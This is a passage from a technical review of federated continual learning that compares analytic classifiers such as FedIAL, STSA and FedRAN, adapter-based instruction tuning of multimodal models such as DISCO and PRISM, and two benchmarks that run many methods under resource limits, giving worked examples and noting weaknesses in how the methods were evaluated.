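To learn a class, a classifier also needs examples from other classes. Suppose a cat photograph has the features (2, 1), and a lorry photograph from a later task has (1, 2). With both photographs in G and λ near 0, the weights for the lorry output are (−0.33, 0.67), which score 1 on the lorry and 0 on the cat. With only the lorry photograph in G, the weights are (0.2, 0.4), which also score 1 on the lorry but 0.8 on the cat.

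In the simplified form, the cat stays in G, and the server only has to add a lorry column to M with zeros for every earlier image. *FedRAN* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) describes this padding explicitly, and STSA also uses it. Neither method needs replay.

FedIAL does need it, because it keeps separate statistics for each class c and solves

W_c = (G_c + λI)⁻¹ M_c, where G_c = Σ w x xᵀ and M_c = Σ w x d

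To compute the target d, FedIAL replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, where ε is very small. The sigmoid function turns a score into a probability, and FedIAL applies its inverse to these values to get d. If ε is 0.01, the targets are 4.6 and −4.6. The weight w has one value for images of class c and another for all other images, so G_c differs between classes.

Each client uses singular value decomposition to write G_c as U S² Uᵀ, and sends U and S instead of G_c. The server places the clients' factors side by side, decomposes the result again, and computes W_c = U (S² + λI)⁻¹ Uᵀ M_c. This gives the same W_c as adding the clients' G_c, but a client may have to send up to 264,000 numbers per class. For 100 classes, that is up to 26 million numbers, compared with about 314,000 for one shared G and M.

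The lorry output has no statistics before lorries arrive, so its G_c contains no cats. FedIAL fills this gap by *coordinated replay* of stored features:

1. Each client keeps up to 500 feature vectors, divided equally among the classes seen so far.
2. When a task begins, clients report how many images of each new class and how many stored vectors of each old class they hold.
3. The server finds the new class with the most images and asks for the same number of examples of every old class. It divides this number among clients in proportion to the vectors they store.
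4. Clients repeat their stored vectors to fill these quotas, compute the statistics for the new outputs and send them.
5. The server solves for the classifier, and clients add a random sample of the new features to their stores.

Suppose the largest new class has 400 images, and three clients hold 5, 10 and 5 cat vectors. Their quotas are 100, 200 and 100, so each client repeats every cat vector 20 times. If clients instead balance old and new classes only within their own data, the combined data can still be unbalanced. Balancing this way lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.5% to 24.2% and raised forgetting from 14 to 72 points.

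Each stored feature vector takes about 2 KB, so a full store of 500 takes only 1 MB. Cutting the store to 100 vectors, which is one per class by the end, lowered final accuracy to 53.1%. Raising it to 2,000 added only 0.3 points.

Replay may not be the only way to provide this evidence. Every old image is a negative example for a new class, with the same weight and target, so a single running total of G over all old images would provide it exactly. FedIAL doesn't keep such a total. Its replay also gives each old class as many examples as the largest new one.

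Dopico-Castro and colleagues prove that the server's classifier equals the one a single computer would calculate from the same data, however the data is split among the clients. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and covers only the data that participating clients supply, including the repeated vectors. In the main tests, only 10 of the 30 clients took part in each task, so the proof doesn't show that FedIAL matches training on all the clients' data.

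### Accuracy and energy

These tests split CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet into ten tasks, and each client held 60% of the classes in a task. Every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-18. FedIAL kept it frozen, STSA trained it only on the first task, and the others trained it on every task. The table gives final average accuracy and forgetting in per cent, and energy in watt-hours.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Forgetting | Energy | TinyImageNet: accuracy | Forgetting | Energy |
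|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 25.0 | 71.4 | 369 | 17.8 | 70.5 | 676 |
| Learning without forgetting | 37.9 | 42.5 | 272 | 31.1 | 45.7 | 509 |
| TARGET | 5.2 | 42.2 | 1,936 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 16,880 |
| LANDER | 28.7 | 64.8 | 2,152 | 11.9 | 16.5 | 3,830 |
| STSA | 52.0 | 11.6 | 95 | 39.4 | 6.1 | 130 |
| FedIAL | 57.5 | 14.0 | 125 | 53.3 | 10.9 | 380 |

FedIAL beat STSA, the best rival, by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.8 on TinyImageNet. It forgot slightly more because it had first reached higher accuracy on each task. It used over 90% less energy than TARGET and LANDER, which train generators, but 1.3 times as much as STSA on CIFAR-100 and about three times as much on TinyImageNet. FedIAL needs more energy than STSA because it solves for each class separately. On TinyImageNet, it took 102 minutes, compared with 76 for learning without forgetting.

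This test may understate how well TARGET and LANDER can perform. Both scored higher in Tran and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, which did not use this pretrained network. TARGET's 5.2% here is also oddly low, given its 34.2% on the harder TinyImageNet.

FedIAL's lead over STSA also depends on how the test divides the classes. With TinyImageNet split into 40 tasks instead of ten, STSA rose to 48.3% and FedIAL stayed at 53.8%, narrowing the gap to 5.5 points. The finer split cut STSA's first task from 20 classes to five. STSA may have improved because training the backbone on a few classes damages features that later classes need, and a smaller first task does less damage.

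FedIAL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed between 57.4% and 57.9% as the split of images across clients went from even to very skewed. Over the same range, STSA fell from 55.3% to 50.4% and learning without forgetting fell from 41.8% to 27.5%. Skew affects STSA's sums no more than FedIAL's, so STSA's drop in accuracy probably comes from the gradient training in the first task.

### Random features and smaller summaries

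A linear classifier can separate only classes that lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. If one class contains the points x = −1 and x = 1 and another contains x = 0, no choice of weight and constant separates them. Giving the classifier the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x) makes them separable, because the features sum to 1 for the first class and 0 for the second.

STSA and FedRAN use this idea by multiplying the backbone's features by a large random matrix and replacing negative results with zero. Clients generate the same matrix from a shared seed, so they can delete it after use. But with 10,000 random features, G has 100 million entries and takes up 400 MB per client and task.

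Guan and colleagues' cheaper variant, STSA-E, leaves out G. Clients send only the sum of the features and the number of images for each class, and the server estimates G from the differences between clients. For a class with one feature, the estimate is

Ĝ = (n − 1)/(K − 1) × Σ C_k²/n_k − (n − K)/(n(K − 1)) × (Σ C_k)²

where K is the number of clients, n_k and C_k are client k's count and sum, and n is the total count. Suppose client A has images with x = 1 and x = 2, and client B has one with x = 3. Both sums are 3, and the estimate is 2 × 13.5 − 1/3 × 36 = 15, close to the true value of 14. If there are too few clients, each one can split its data into several parts and report each part separately.

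The estimate is right on average if every client's images of a class are a random sample of that class. This holds when one hospital has more pneumonia scans than another, but it fails when the hospitals' scanners make their scans look different. Simulated clients that differ only in their mix of labels would not reveal the problem.

FedRAN, published in June 2026, compresses G instead of estimating it. Each client finds the directions in which its random features vary most and sends the server up to 2,048 of the 8,192 directions. The server merges these across clients, then with those from earlier tasks, and solves for the classifier using only the merged directions.

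On CIFAR-100 with five tasks, five clients and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, FedRAN sent 134 MB per client and task, STSA-E 195 MB and TARGET 4,284 MB. Client and server computation for a task took 3.5 seconds with FedRAN, 1.8 seconds with STSA-E and more than five minutes with the methods that train by gradient descent. FedRAN's accuracy averaged over all stages was 2.3 to 4.8 points above STSA-E's, depending on how uneven the clients were. After the last task, its lead was 0.6 to 3.1 points.

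FedRAN reaches a final accuracy of about 67% there, higher than FedIAL's 57.5%, but the tests differ in their backbones, tasks and clients. All five of FedRAN's clients contributed to every task.

FedRAN can also use unlabelled images. A client averages the features of its labelled images in each class, then gives each unlabelled image the label of the closest average if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5. With 20% of the images labelled, this raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three datasets.

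These methods would suit phones better than most continual learning methods do, because a client can take part once and keep nothing afterwards, except in FedIAL, where clients have to keep their stores. But as with FCLPF, a client with only one image of a class would reveal that image's features, here as a column of M. STSA's server needs only totals, so secure aggregation could hide the column. STSA-E needs each client's sums separately, and FedRAN and FedIAL merge each client's factors, so secure aggregation wouldn't work with these three methods as they stand.

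### Adapting the backbone once, or a little at a time

Dopico-Castro and colleagues tested a harder case with ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. They used ViT-B/16, a *vision transformer*, which splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. To each of its blocks they added an *adapter*, a pair of small layers that compresses the block's input to 64 numbers, expands it again, and adds 0.3 times the result to the block's output. Clients trained the adapters by FedAvg for 20 rounds on the first task, froze them, and used the closed-form solution from then on.

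| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STSA | 62.97 | 6.48 | 401 |
| FedIAL, backbone frozen throughout | 66.04 | 3.82 | 504 |
| FedIAL, adapters trained on the first task only | 72.00 | 2.97 | 588 |
| FedIAL, adapters trained on every task | 72.20 | 3.93 | 2,400 |

Adapting once, early on, reached 72.00% accuracy, compared with 72.20% for continuous adaptation, and used a quarter of the energy. The test favours early adaptation because all ten tasks contain the same kinds of artwork, so the adapters can learn the change in style from the 20 classes in the first task.

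Other methods keep the backbone frozen but train a small number of extra values. In *Handling Spatial-Temporal Data Heterogeneity for Federated Continual Learning via Tail Anchor*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train 253,440 values, about 2% as many as a ResNet-18 has. Some are *prompts*, extra items that the client adds to the sequence of image patches, and the others are *tail anchors*, which the client mixes into the backbone's output. For each class, the server picks the client's average feature vector that is least similar to the rest and uses it as a fixed point. Clients train the anchors to keep the features of that class's images near this point.

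Five clients each learned five tasks of eight classes, and the researchers scored the combined model on each client's own test images. After the last task, accuracy was 89.4% on CIFAR-100 and 85.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 72.3% and 63.2% without the anchors. A frozen vision transformer with an ordinary averaged classifier reached 67.3% and 57.9%. These scores can't be compared with FedIAL's, because FedIAL's cover all the classes at once and each client here held only 40. The server also needed its own small set of images, 20 per class for CIFAR-100.

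*Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) presents TRPE, a *prompt expansion* method, which gives each task its own prompt and a key for finding it. For a test image, the model finds the key that best matches the image's features, adds that task's prompt and chooses among all the classes. When a new task arrives, the server checks which old tasks are related to it, so a task containing lorries can start from the prompt of an earlier task containing buses.

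TRPE also drops the assumption that the server knows when new classes arrive and how many there are. As in GLFC, a client reports a new task when the entropy of its predictions jumps, here by at least 0.9. The clients then send their average features for each class, and a second server groups similar averages and counts the groups. A group needs at least three averages, so the count could miss a disease that only one or two hospitals have seen.

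On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, TRPE reached 87.6% accuracy. Picking the extra prompts at random lowered this to 80.4%, so the choice of related tasks matters. With the same type of backbone and number of tasks, Arockiaraj and colleagues reported about 90% for both FedRAN and STSA-E, and between 56% and 75% for three other prompt methods. The set-ups differ, but these results give little reason to train prompts for every task when the features are already good.

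Training prompts or adapters later also conflicts with the additive sums, because it changes the network's features, and the G, M and stored vectors from earlier tasks no longer match them. Clients could recompute these only from the old images, which they may have deleted.

### How much the pretrained backbone contributes

Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good results. In FedIAL's tests, elastic weight consolidation started from the same pretrained network but reached only 25.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, because clients kept changing the network. When Dopico-Castro and colleagues froze the network but trained the last layer by ordinary gradient descent and averaging, accuracy was 48.7%. Solving for the classifier exactly raised it to 57.5%, a gain of about 9 points, which is much smaller than the combined effect of freezing the network and replaying features.

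A better backbone can matter more than a better classifier. On CIFAR-100, FedRAN's final accuracy was about 67% with ResNet-18 and about 90% with ViT-B/16, even though the ViT-B/16 test had twice as many tasks. FedRAN's random features and compression made a smaller difference. With ViT-B/16, plain least squares on the backbone's own features averaged 87.7% accuracy over the stages, and the full method averaged 94.0%.

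Dong and colleagues ran the same methods on three vision transformers that differed only in their pretraining. One learned from the labelled images of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories. The other two, DINO and iBOT, learned from the smaller ImageNet-1K without its labels. The table shows TRPE's final accuracy in per cent with ten tasks. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

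| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 87.6 | 83.9 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, DINO | 81.9 | 75.0 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, iBOT | 81.3 | 74.4 | 66.1 |

The 9-point gap on birds is larger than TRPE's lead over its best rival there, which was at most 3.6 points on any of the three backbones.

Much of this pretraining also overlaps with the tests. ImageNet-R uses ImageNet classes, and the final training stage of the ViT-B/16 that Dopico-Castro and colleagues used was on labelled ImageNet-1K images. The backbone had therefore already learned the classes that were new to the clients, although mainly from photographs. The result shows that the method can extend a classifier to concepts the backbone has already learned, but gives no evidence about concepts absent from its pretraining.

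It is less clear whether the pretraining data overlapped with TinyImageNet. Dopico-Castro and colleagues say their ResNet-18 was pretrained on Flickr and Instagram photographs that do not overlap with the tests. But PyTorch's *Semi-supervised and semi-weakly supervised ImageNet Models*, the page for the networks released with the pretraining work they cite, lists a final stage of training on labelled ImageNet-1K for every model. TinyImageNet takes its classes and photographs from ImageNet. If FedIAL used the released weights, its backbone had already learned all 200 classes, perhaps from the same photographs.

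Dopico-Castro and colleagues don't state which pretrained weights they used. Every method in their comparison started from the same ones, but if the pretraining data overlapped with the test classes, FedIAL would still have an advantage over methods that retrain the network, because freezing the network would preserve its knowledge of those classes. That could help explain why FedIAL's lead over STSA was larger on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

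### When later data leaves the backbone's range

The closed-form solution gives the best least-squares classifier for the backbone's features. If the backbone gives two diseases nearly the same features, no amount of data will help the classifier separate them. Dopico-Castro and colleagues say a frozen backbone may fall short on medical and satellite images.

Arockiaraj and colleagues did test such images, using VTAB, a collection of natural, medical and satellite pictures. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, FedRAN reached a final accuracy of 88.2%, which suggests that frozen features transfer better than one might fear. However, that figure is an average over all the kinds of image. Telling a satellite picture from a photograph of an animal is easy, so the average can be high even if accuracy within one specialised kind is poor.

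Frozen backbones did much worse when the classes stayed the same and the images changed. Dong and colleagues used photographs of 31 kinds of office object, first from a digital camera, then from a webcam, then from Amazon's website. TRPE reached 48.1%, and the next-best method reached 45.1%. Because the backbone was frozen, only the small trained parts could adapt to each new kind of image, and they did so poorly.

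A hospital that replaces its scanner after the first task could face the same problem, because FedIAL's adapters would have learned from the old scans. The hospital could retrain the adapters, but it would then need to rebuild its statistics from images it may no longer have. Keeping the old adapters takes less work, and whether they perform well enough depends on how much the new scans differ from the old ones.

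Real drift is also a problem for STSA, FedRAN and FedIAL, because their totals count old and new data equally. After a firm reclassifies its newsletters, the outdated labels remain in M. If the server keeps each month's totals separately, it can subtract the outdated months, just as removing client A from the first example leaves totals of 9 and 15 and a weight of 1.667. With FedRAN the subtraction would be only approximate, because compression has already discarded part of G.

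## Federated continual instruction tuning: whether general-purpose models remove the limit

FedIAL has to add an output to its classifier for every new class, but a model that takes an image and a written instruction and replies in text can name a new disease without a new output, using words it can already produce. Engineers adapt such a model by *instruction tuning*, which means training it on instructions paired with correct responses. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to each successive piece of the correct response, so the same loss works for labelling a photograph, reading a chart and doing a sum.

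The engineer therefore no longer has to set a list of answers in advance or write a new loss for each task. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how far this helps in *Federated Continual Instruction Tuning*, where clients tuned one general-purpose model on a sequence of different tasks. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which connects an image encoder to a language model with about 7 billion weights. The model averaged about 30% on the benchmark's datasets before tuning and about 65% after training on all of them together.

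The model therefore starts ahead of a classifier that has no output for the right answer. But two features of the benchmark make the model's starting score look low. Guo and colleagues chose datasets that the model had not trained on or did badly on. They also count a short answer as right only if the model's whole reply appears within the reference answer. If the reference answer were "Killer whale", the reply "Whale" would count as right, but "This is a killer whale" would not. So part of what the model learns in tuning is how to phrase its answers.

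### Twelve datasets in four settings

The twelve datasets contain photographs, artistic pictures, icons, charts, scientific figures, tables, book covers and computer-generated scenes. In most, the correct answer is a word, a number or the letter of an option. One requires captions, which Guo and colleagues score by averaging seven measures of similarity to human captions.

The datasets form two sequences. The longer one has eight stages with one dataset each, starting with artistic pictures of objects and ending with questions about computer-generated vehicles. The shorter one has four stages, which cover general abilities, mathematics, charts and everything else, and each stage mixes several datasets.

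Each sequence has two versions, which makes four settings. In the *homogeneous* version, all clients learn the same task in a given stage. In the *heterogeneous* version, clients may learn different datasets during the same stage, and a dataset can reappear later.

Each stage has ten rounds, and five of the 50 clients take part in each round. A parameter β sets how unevenly the data is spread over clients, and lower values give more uneven splits. Clients can use only the current stage's data. The main score is the average over all tasks after the last stage, which is the same as final average accuracy except for the captions.

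### Averaging low-rank adapters

Sending 7 billion weights back and forth in every round would be very expensive, so clients keep most of the model fixed and train small additions to it called *low-rank adapters*, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, as in this benchmark, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. In FCIT, clients train only the adapters and the *projector*, which converts image features into a form the language model can use.

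The server can average adapters with FedAvg, but averaging B and A separately isn't the same as averaging the weight changes BA. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and one client has B = 1 and A = 1 while another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both clients add 1 to the weight, but B and A both average to 0, so the averaged adapter adds nothing. Starting every client from the same adapter makes such mismatches less likely, as McMahan and colleagues found for whole networks.

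Plain federated tuning trains one adapter through every stage. The weights W₀ stay fixed, but each new task changes the same B and A, so the adapter can forget earlier tasks.

### Storing one adapter per task

DISCO, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, keeps a separate adapter for each task and works out which one to use from the wording of the instructions:

1. Each client runs its instructions through a fixed text encoder from CLIP, a public model that relates text to images. It averages the features into an *identity token* and sends this to the server with its adapter.
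2. The server compares the token with those of the adapters it already stores. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.9, it treats the tasks as the same and averages the client's adapter into the stored one. Otherwise it stores a new adapter.
3. The server sends all the adapters to the next clients. Each client uses its own instructions to decide whether to continue training one of them or start another.
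4. At test time, the model compares the user's instruction with every identity token and mixes the adapters accordingly.

If s_i is the similarity to token i, adapter i gets the weight

α_i = e^(s_i / 0.05) / Σ e^(s_j / 0.05), summed over all stored adapters j

Suppose an instruction has similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75 to three tokens. The corresponding adapters get weights of 94%, 5% and 2%, so the best match has by far the most influence. Using the similarities as weights would give all three adapters a large influence, and an adapter trained to write captions could spoil a one-word answer.

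In the eight-stage homogeneous test, the method scored highest with these weights, at 56.2%, compared with 55.7% with only the best match, 52.8% with the raw similarities and 51.7% with every adapter at full strength.

### What plain tuning loses and DISCO recovers

The table gives final scores in per cent with β = 1.0. Joint training means training one model on all the datasets at once, without federated learning.

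| Setting | Untuned | Plain federated tuning | Best rival | DISCO | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task for all clients, 4 stages | 30.6 | 49.7 | 50.9 | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| Same task for all clients, 8 stages | 29.1 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Different tasks, 4 stages | 30.6 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Different tasks, 8 stages | 29.1 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 63.3 | 66.6 |

In the eight-stage homogeneous test, plain tuning finished 19 points below joint training. DISCO recovered nine of these points. Elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting each recovered less than one.

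Most of the loss seems to come from the sequence of tasks, not from averaging across clients. Guo and colleagues' "Individual" baseline, apparently a separate adapter trained with federated learning for each task, reached 63.9%, less than 3 points below joint training. Making the data more uneven across clients also had little effect: plain tuning scored 48.0% with β at 5.0 and 46.2% with β at 0.5.

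Plain tuning lost much less when clients learned different tasks at the same time. Each stage then covers several datasets, and some of them return later, which makes the training more like joint training. This result does not apply to hospitals that see each disease only once.

### When the wording doesn't reveal the task

DISCO selects adapters by text alone, which worked slightly better than using images or both. But the wording of a question often reveals which dataset it comes from. Every question about an artistic picture has the same wording, and the questions about one set of charts always ask for the option letter "at the end".

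*Beyond Routing Saturation* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such clues. Its benchmark, FLEX, has 34 tasks and gives datasets with similar questions the same template. It does not use federated learning, so it isolates the choice of adapter. DISCO gave the correct adapter the most weight for only 64% of test inputs and scored 50.3. When the researchers supplied the correct adapter every time, DISCO scored 60.0.

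They then replaced DISCO's adapter selection with a small network for each task, trained to reproduce that task's image and text features. A low reconstruction error suggests that an input belongs to the task. This raised the share of correct choices to 80% and the score to 54.9, still 5 points below the score when the correct adapter is supplied.

Yi and colleagues point out that choosing an adapter is itself class-incremental learning, with each task as a class. A model that depends on separate adapters therefore still has to identify the task, as FedProTIP does, even if it replies in free text.

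The effect of choosing the wrong adapter varies. Yi and colleagues forced a simpler system, with one adapter per task, to make six of its common mistakes. Scores fell by 12.5 points on average and by 45 in the worst case, when the system confused two groups of ImageNet classes. But confusing two similar sets of questions about photographs raised the score by 2 points. A mixture of adapters can therefore do better than the single best match.

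Matching by wording causes other problems in a federation. If two firms phrase the same task differently, the server may keep their adapters separate. It will average their adapters if both ask "Is this message spam?", even if they apply opposite rules. A firm that reclassifies its newsletters will keep the same identity token, because the question has not changed. As with FedDrift, secure aggregation would not work, and all clients may receive an adapter that only one of them trained.

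### Protecting adapters that several tasks share

Some systems limit storage by having a fixed number of adapters and a *router*, a small network that sends each input to one or a few of them. The router is meant to send different tasks to different adapters. *PRISM* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) tested this with six tasks and four adapters. The router sent most of each task's inputs to one adapter, but some tasks had to share. In the shared adapters, the similarity between two tasks' gradients was zero or negative in 43 of 45 comparisons, so training on one task tended to harm the other or at least not help it. Freezing the router after the first task reduced forgetting only from 7.1 to 6.8 points.

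The PRISM method protects each adapter directly. After every task, clients summarise the main directions of the gradients in each adapter, and the server merges the summaries. In later tasks, clients remove any part of an update that lies along these directions.

FedProTIP similarly protects the directions of a layer's inputs, but this works badly when the base model is fixed, because all tasks then produce inputs in much the same directions. If the inputs vary in 100 directions and the method protects 75 for each task, any two tasks must share at least 50 of their 75 protected directions, or 67%. Wu and colleagues measured an overlap of 70% to 74% for inputs and only 15% to 19% for gradients. Protecting gradient directions therefore leaves more room for new tasks.

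This protection remains after averaging, unlike that of elastic weight consolidation, because all clients avoid the same directions. If no client's update has a component along a protected direction, the average of the updates has none either.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B and moderately uneven clients, PRISM scored 66.3% on the six tasks, compared with 24.1% for the untuned model and 72.2% for joint training. On a separate sequence of ten tasks, the scores were 47.7%, 21.6% and 52.7%, respectively. PRISM beat the best competing federated method by 3.2 points on six tasks and 6.1 on ten. These tests used five clients and a single round of averaging per task, so they provide little evidence about longer federated training.

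Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer base model, scored about six to eight points lower than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because of how Qwen phrases its answers, since the test requires exact matches. Comparisons between base models on such tests can therefore be misleading.

*Less Is More in Federated Continual Learning* (ICML 2026) introduces RieSelect, a method in which clients send only the changes that help with new tasks and are unlikely to damage old abilities. Sending fewer changes also reduces communication.

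### Rumours and disasters on social media

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a sequence closer to a real stream. Ten clients tuned MiniCPM-V 2.6, a model for images and text, to classify posts about seven news events or seven categories of disaster information. The classes arrived in three groups.

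Their method, FedCMM, combines three protections. Each client trains a small generator that produces artificial features of old posts for replay, instead of keeping the posts. The method applies elastic weight consolidation separately to the image encoder, the language model and the projector. The server discards any update whose cosine similarity to the average direction is below 0.5.

The table shows final accuracy in per cent and *backward transfer* in percentage points. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the model learned them.

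| Method | News: accuracy | Backward transfer | Disasters: accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 73.8 | −22.7 | 70.9 | −24.9 |
| FedWeIT | 80.4 | −14.9 | 79.4 | −15.2 |
| FedCMM | 86.3 | −8.7 | 84.4 | −8.8 |
| Joint training | 89.2 | – | 91.4 | – |

FedCMM came within 3 points of joint training on news and 7 on disasters, but the sequence had only three tasks. Discarding unusual updates could also hurt, because the only client to see a new kind of event may send an update unlike everyone else's.

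Liu and colleagues also report *forward transfer*, which they define as accuracy on the next task before training on it. No method exceeded 2.5%. Wu and colleagues give the same definition, but their untuned model has a forward transfer near zero despite an accuracy of 24%, so their figures seem to measure the gain over the untuned model. That gain was 2.5 points for PRISM on six tasks. By either measure, tuning on earlier tasks gave the model almost no advantage on the next one before it trained on that task.

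### Sharing an encoder between tasks

Clients with different tasks can also cooperate without a general-purpose model. *Multi-task Federated Learning with Encoder-Decoder Structure* (Zhou, Bao and colleagues, 2025) splits each network into an *encoder*, which extracts features from the input, and a *decoder*, which turns them into the answer for one task. The server specifies the encoder for all clients, and only clients with the same task need the same decoder.

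In M-Fed, the server first averages the complete models of clients with the same task. It then averages the encoders across tasks and sends out the results. Each client starts from its own task's model and adds a penalty for moving far from the shared encoder, which is gentler than replacing its encoder. Suppose an encoder weight is 0.40 for clients that outline objects and 0.60 for clients that estimate distances. With equal weighting, the shared value is 0.50. The first group starts at 0.40, and the penalty pulls the weight towards 0.50 as far as the group's task allows. The penalty is weak while a client's weights are changing quickly and grows as they settle.

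Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy on four tasks with two collections of photographs, but the tasks were all known in advance. Adding a new task requires a new decoder, code to train it and labelled examples, and M-Fed includes no protection against forgetting.

Another approach is to train the shared encoder before anyone has chosen a task. Hospitals can do this with *self-supervised learning*, which takes its training target from the data itself, for instance by hiding parts of a scan and having the network fill them in. Each hospital then adds a small output layer and trains it on a few labelled scans, without having to disclose its task to the server. A hospital that joins later can use the same encoder for a task nobody had considered. The quality of the encoder's features limits performance on every later task, as with FedIAL's frozen backbone.

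### What a new task or a new kind of input still needs

Google's synthetic text for Gboard can train several models, but engineers still define each task separately. The approaches below reduce that work by different amounts.

| Approach | To add a task | Labels | What clients must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model with adapters | Write the task as an image, an instruction and a text response | Correct responses for each task | Base model, adapter shape and, for DISCO, text encoder |
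| M-Fed | Build and train a decoder | Labelled examples for each task | Encoder, plus the decoder among clients with the same task |
| Self-supervised encoder | Train a small output layer | None for the encoder, some for each task | Encoder and the training exercise |

None of them takes a new kind of input without further work. The FCIT datasets range from photographs to tables, but the model receives them all as images with text. A hospital with heart recordings could plot them as charts and lose some detail. Otherwise it would need an encoder for recordings, a way to connect it to the language model, and examples that pair recordings with text. With M-Fed or a self-supervised encoder, clients would have to agree on a new encoder and train it together.

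Many clients also lack the computing power to take part. Adapters make the messages small, but each client still has to run the whole base model during training. At two bytes per weight, 7 billion weights take up 14 GB before training begins. Liu and colleagues used a version of their model compressed to four bits per weight, which would reduce 14 GB to 3.5 GB. *Large–Small Model Collaborative Framework for Federated Continual Learning* (2025) instead pairs a large model with small ones that clients can train on their private data.

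Open-ended tasks also make harmful updates harder to spot, because the server has no fixed set of answers to test against. *Safe-FCL* (2026) notes that research on continual federated tuning has focused on retaining knowledge, with little study of malicious clients whose updates change over time. Methods that preserve old adapters could also preserve a malicious one.

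## Two benchmarks that compare the methods under common rules

Most tests so far come from researchers proposing a new method, and the new method usually performs best. The tests also differ so much that FedDrift easily beat FedAvg in one paper and clearly lost to it in another. Two benchmarks run many methods under one set of rules to remove these differences. *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the memory, computation and labelled data available to each method. *HERO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varies how much clients' data differ and whether clients learn tasks in the same order.

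Both benchmarks include the same class-incremental test, which splits CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and shares the data among 20 clients. Their scores on it differ widely, even though the common setup should make them easy to compare.

### Limits on memory, computation and labels

Li and colleagues ran twelve methods on six datasets. Three of these (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) add new classes over time. The other three keep the same classes while the images change, for example from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

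The benchmark limits memory, computation and labels, which are all scarce on phones and small devices. The memory limit is the number of stored or artificial images a client may keep. The computation limit is the number of training steps, including any used to train a generator or run distillation. If a generator takes half of 900 steps, only 450 remain for the model. The label limit is the share of images that have labels, and every method trains only on the labelled images.

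Re-Fed, one of the methods that did well, tries to store the most useful images. Each client trains its own extra model, which reflects both its local data and the global model. The client uses this model to score its images and keeps those with the highest scores.

With ample resources (1,000 stored images, 900 steps and all labels), FedAvg finished CIFAR-100 with 25.1% accuracy. The eleven specialised methods scored between 24.0% and 28.4%, a gain of at most 3.3 points over FedAvg. The two best methods also ran under different conditions from the rest. FOT reached 28.4% using AlexNet because it was unstable with ResNet-18, which most of the others used. CFeD, 0.1 points behind, distils on public images that the other methods do not receive.

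Re-Fed came next with 27.6%, but FedAvg with a store of randomly chosen images reached 27.1%, so choosing the images carefully added only half a point on CIFAR-100. It added 2.7 points on TinyImageNet. GLFC scored 26.7%, below random replay. Some of the people who created the benchmark had also developed Re-Fed, and one of them, Dong, had led the work on GLFC.

FedWeIT scored 26.0%, less than a point above FedAvg. In its original tests, the model was given the task each image belonged to, but Li and colleagues changed it to choose among all the classes.

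Methods that generate old data did well only on simple images. On the digits, FedCIL scored 85.1% and FedAvg 80.1%, but on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, FedCIL scored slightly lower than FedAvg.

Li and colleagues then imposed all three limits at once, on five of the methods. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ample | CIFAR-100, limited | Digits, ample | Digits, limited |
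|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 25.1 | 4.9 | 80.1 | 72.0 |
| FedProx | 25.2 | 4.6 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| FedCIL | 24.9 | 3.8 | 85.1 | 54.9 |
| FOT | 28.4 | 4.9 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
| FedWeIT | 26.0 | 6.0 | 81.7 | 71.6 |

A model that recognised the ten newest classes of CIFAR-100 perfectly and no others would score 10%. None of the five methods reached that, so the limits were harsh enough to stop the models from learning even the current task properly. The results on digits are more informative about the methods. There, FedCIL fell from first to last of the five because its generator used computation that the model needed.

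Testing the limits one at a time showed where each technique is vulnerable:

- **Storing real images** depends on memory and labels together, since only labelled images are worth storing. A small store helps a lot, and the benefit then levels off.
- **Generating images** depends first on memory, which has to hold the artificial images, and then on computation.
- **Distillation** needs little memory but a lot of computation.
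- **FedAvg and FOT** lose least when computation is short, although other methods overtake them when it is plentiful.

Li and colleagues recommend distillation when resources are scarce. Their results support this for a device with little storage, but not for one with a slow processor.

For most methods, adding labels clearly helped until about 70% of the images had them. On the digits, however, a modest share of labels was enough.

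Price is part of the case for limiting memory, but for small images, rules about how long a client may keep personal data are a more realistic reason. Li and colleagues put storage on an iPhone at about $0.49 a gigabyte, eight times the price for a computer. At that price, the 3 MB needed to store 1,000 CIFAR images costs a fraction of a cent.

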